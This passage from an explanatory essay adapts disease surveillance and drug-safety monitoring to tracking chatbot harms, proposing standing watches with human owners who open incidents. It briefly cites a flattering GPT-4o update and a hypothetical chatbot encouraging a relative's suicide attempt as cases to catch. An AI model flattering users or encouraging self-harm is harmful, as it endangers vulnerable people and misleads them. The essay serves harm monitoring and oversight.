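| | Incident lifecycle | Disease surveillance | Drug-safety monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | What failed, and how can we stop it? | Is the rate changing? | Does this product cause this harm, and in whom? |
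| Evidence | Logs and affected systems | Cases, compared with the number of people exposed | Reports of suspected side effects, followed by studies |
| Usual action | Contain, remove and restore | Do more or less as the rate changes | Warn, restrict or withdraw |
| End | Closure | None | When nobody uses the product any more |

Disease surveillance has used cumulative sums for decades. *Using Laboratory-Based Surveillance Data for Prevention* (1997) borrowed the method from factories to detect *Salmonella* outbreaks. It found every known outbreak in some US states but missed the only known outbreak in another. Heidema and colleagues had better results with chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, detecting nine major outbreaks among travellers with one false alarm. According to *Using statistical methods and genotyping to detect tuberculosis outbreaks*, the user has to specify the background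 rate, the increase worth detecting and the acceptable false alarm rate. A company monitoring a chatbot this way would have to make the same three choices.

Abraham and colleagues adapt surveillance to AI by placing each type of harm in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "endemic", where the harm persists at a steady level. An endemic harm can be mitigated or unmitigated, which gives a company a realistic goal when it can't eliminate the harm. The researchers want experts to decide the phase because their statistical models performed poorly on their own. For self-driving cars, phases based on news reports matched those based on California's mandatory collision reports in only 15% of months, and about 10% would match by chance. The news reports reached the database 170 days late on average. OpenAI has much better data on its own product than any outsider,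 but its February 2026 follow-up, *An update on our mental health-related work*, gave no new estimates of distress, leaving only one set of figures, which can't show a trend.

Drug-safety monitoring seems the closer model for ChatGPT, because a medicine also has a maker, real benefits, and side effects that harm some people more than others. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and analysts look for any that appear unusually often in the reports on a particular drug. Similarly, if 4% of the reports about one chatbot mentioned lost sleep, compared with 1% for its competitors, somebody should investigate. Publicity alone might explain the difference, so the next step is a study. Drug regulators can then add a warning or restrict who takes the drug, without having to decide whether an "incident" is over.

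The comparison with medicines is limited because a company can change a chatbot every week under the same name, while a tablet keeps the same ingredients for years. Reports about a chatbot would therefore need to include the model version, as well as some measure of how much the person had used it, which is the closest equivalent to a dose.

### From a standing watch to an incident

A company can combine these methods with the lifecycle by keeping a standing watch, which is continuous monitoring with a named owner and no end date. When a measure crosses its threshold, the owner investigates and opens a conventional incident if a response is needed.

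If the cumulative sum raised an alarm for the support assistant, the owner would make three checks. She would first make sure the data was sound, since a new complaints form can raise the count by itself. She would then read a sample of recent complaints. Finally, she would look for a change near the last day the total was zero. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists data updates, retraining and responses to earlier incidents among the points where things can go wrong. If a new fine-tune went live that week, the owner would declare an incident, and staff could switch it off. If she found only a gradual build-up of outdated help documents, updating them would be ordinary maintenance.

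The decision should stay with a person. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes a monitoring service at Carnegie Mellon University in which three reviewers check health data every day. Its users found full automation unacceptable, partly because a model might take days to adapt to changes in how people report cases. A second alarm can add some reassurance. Disease control staff in Tianjin, China, confirmed a flu outbreak in schools only after two alarms in a row, according to *Outbreak detection and evaluation of a school-based influenza-like-illness syndromic surveillance in Tianjin*. With a cumulative sum, however, the second day's total includes the first day's, so two alarms are much weaker evidence than two independent tests.

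The same arrangement could work for a chatbot's answers to people in distress. Suppose 3% of these answers normally fall short of the company's standard, and the share rises to 6% after a new release. The lifecycle fits this incident, which starts with the release, affects the conversations that version answered, can be addressed by withdrawing the version, and ends when the share is back to 3%. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was a similar case. Monitoring would continue after the incident closed, and the company could keep trying to lower the 3%.

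One grave case is enough to declare an incident, as it is with a leaked address. If a family reports that a chatbot encouraged a relative to attempt suicide, the company should declare one that day, even if its weekly figures look normal.
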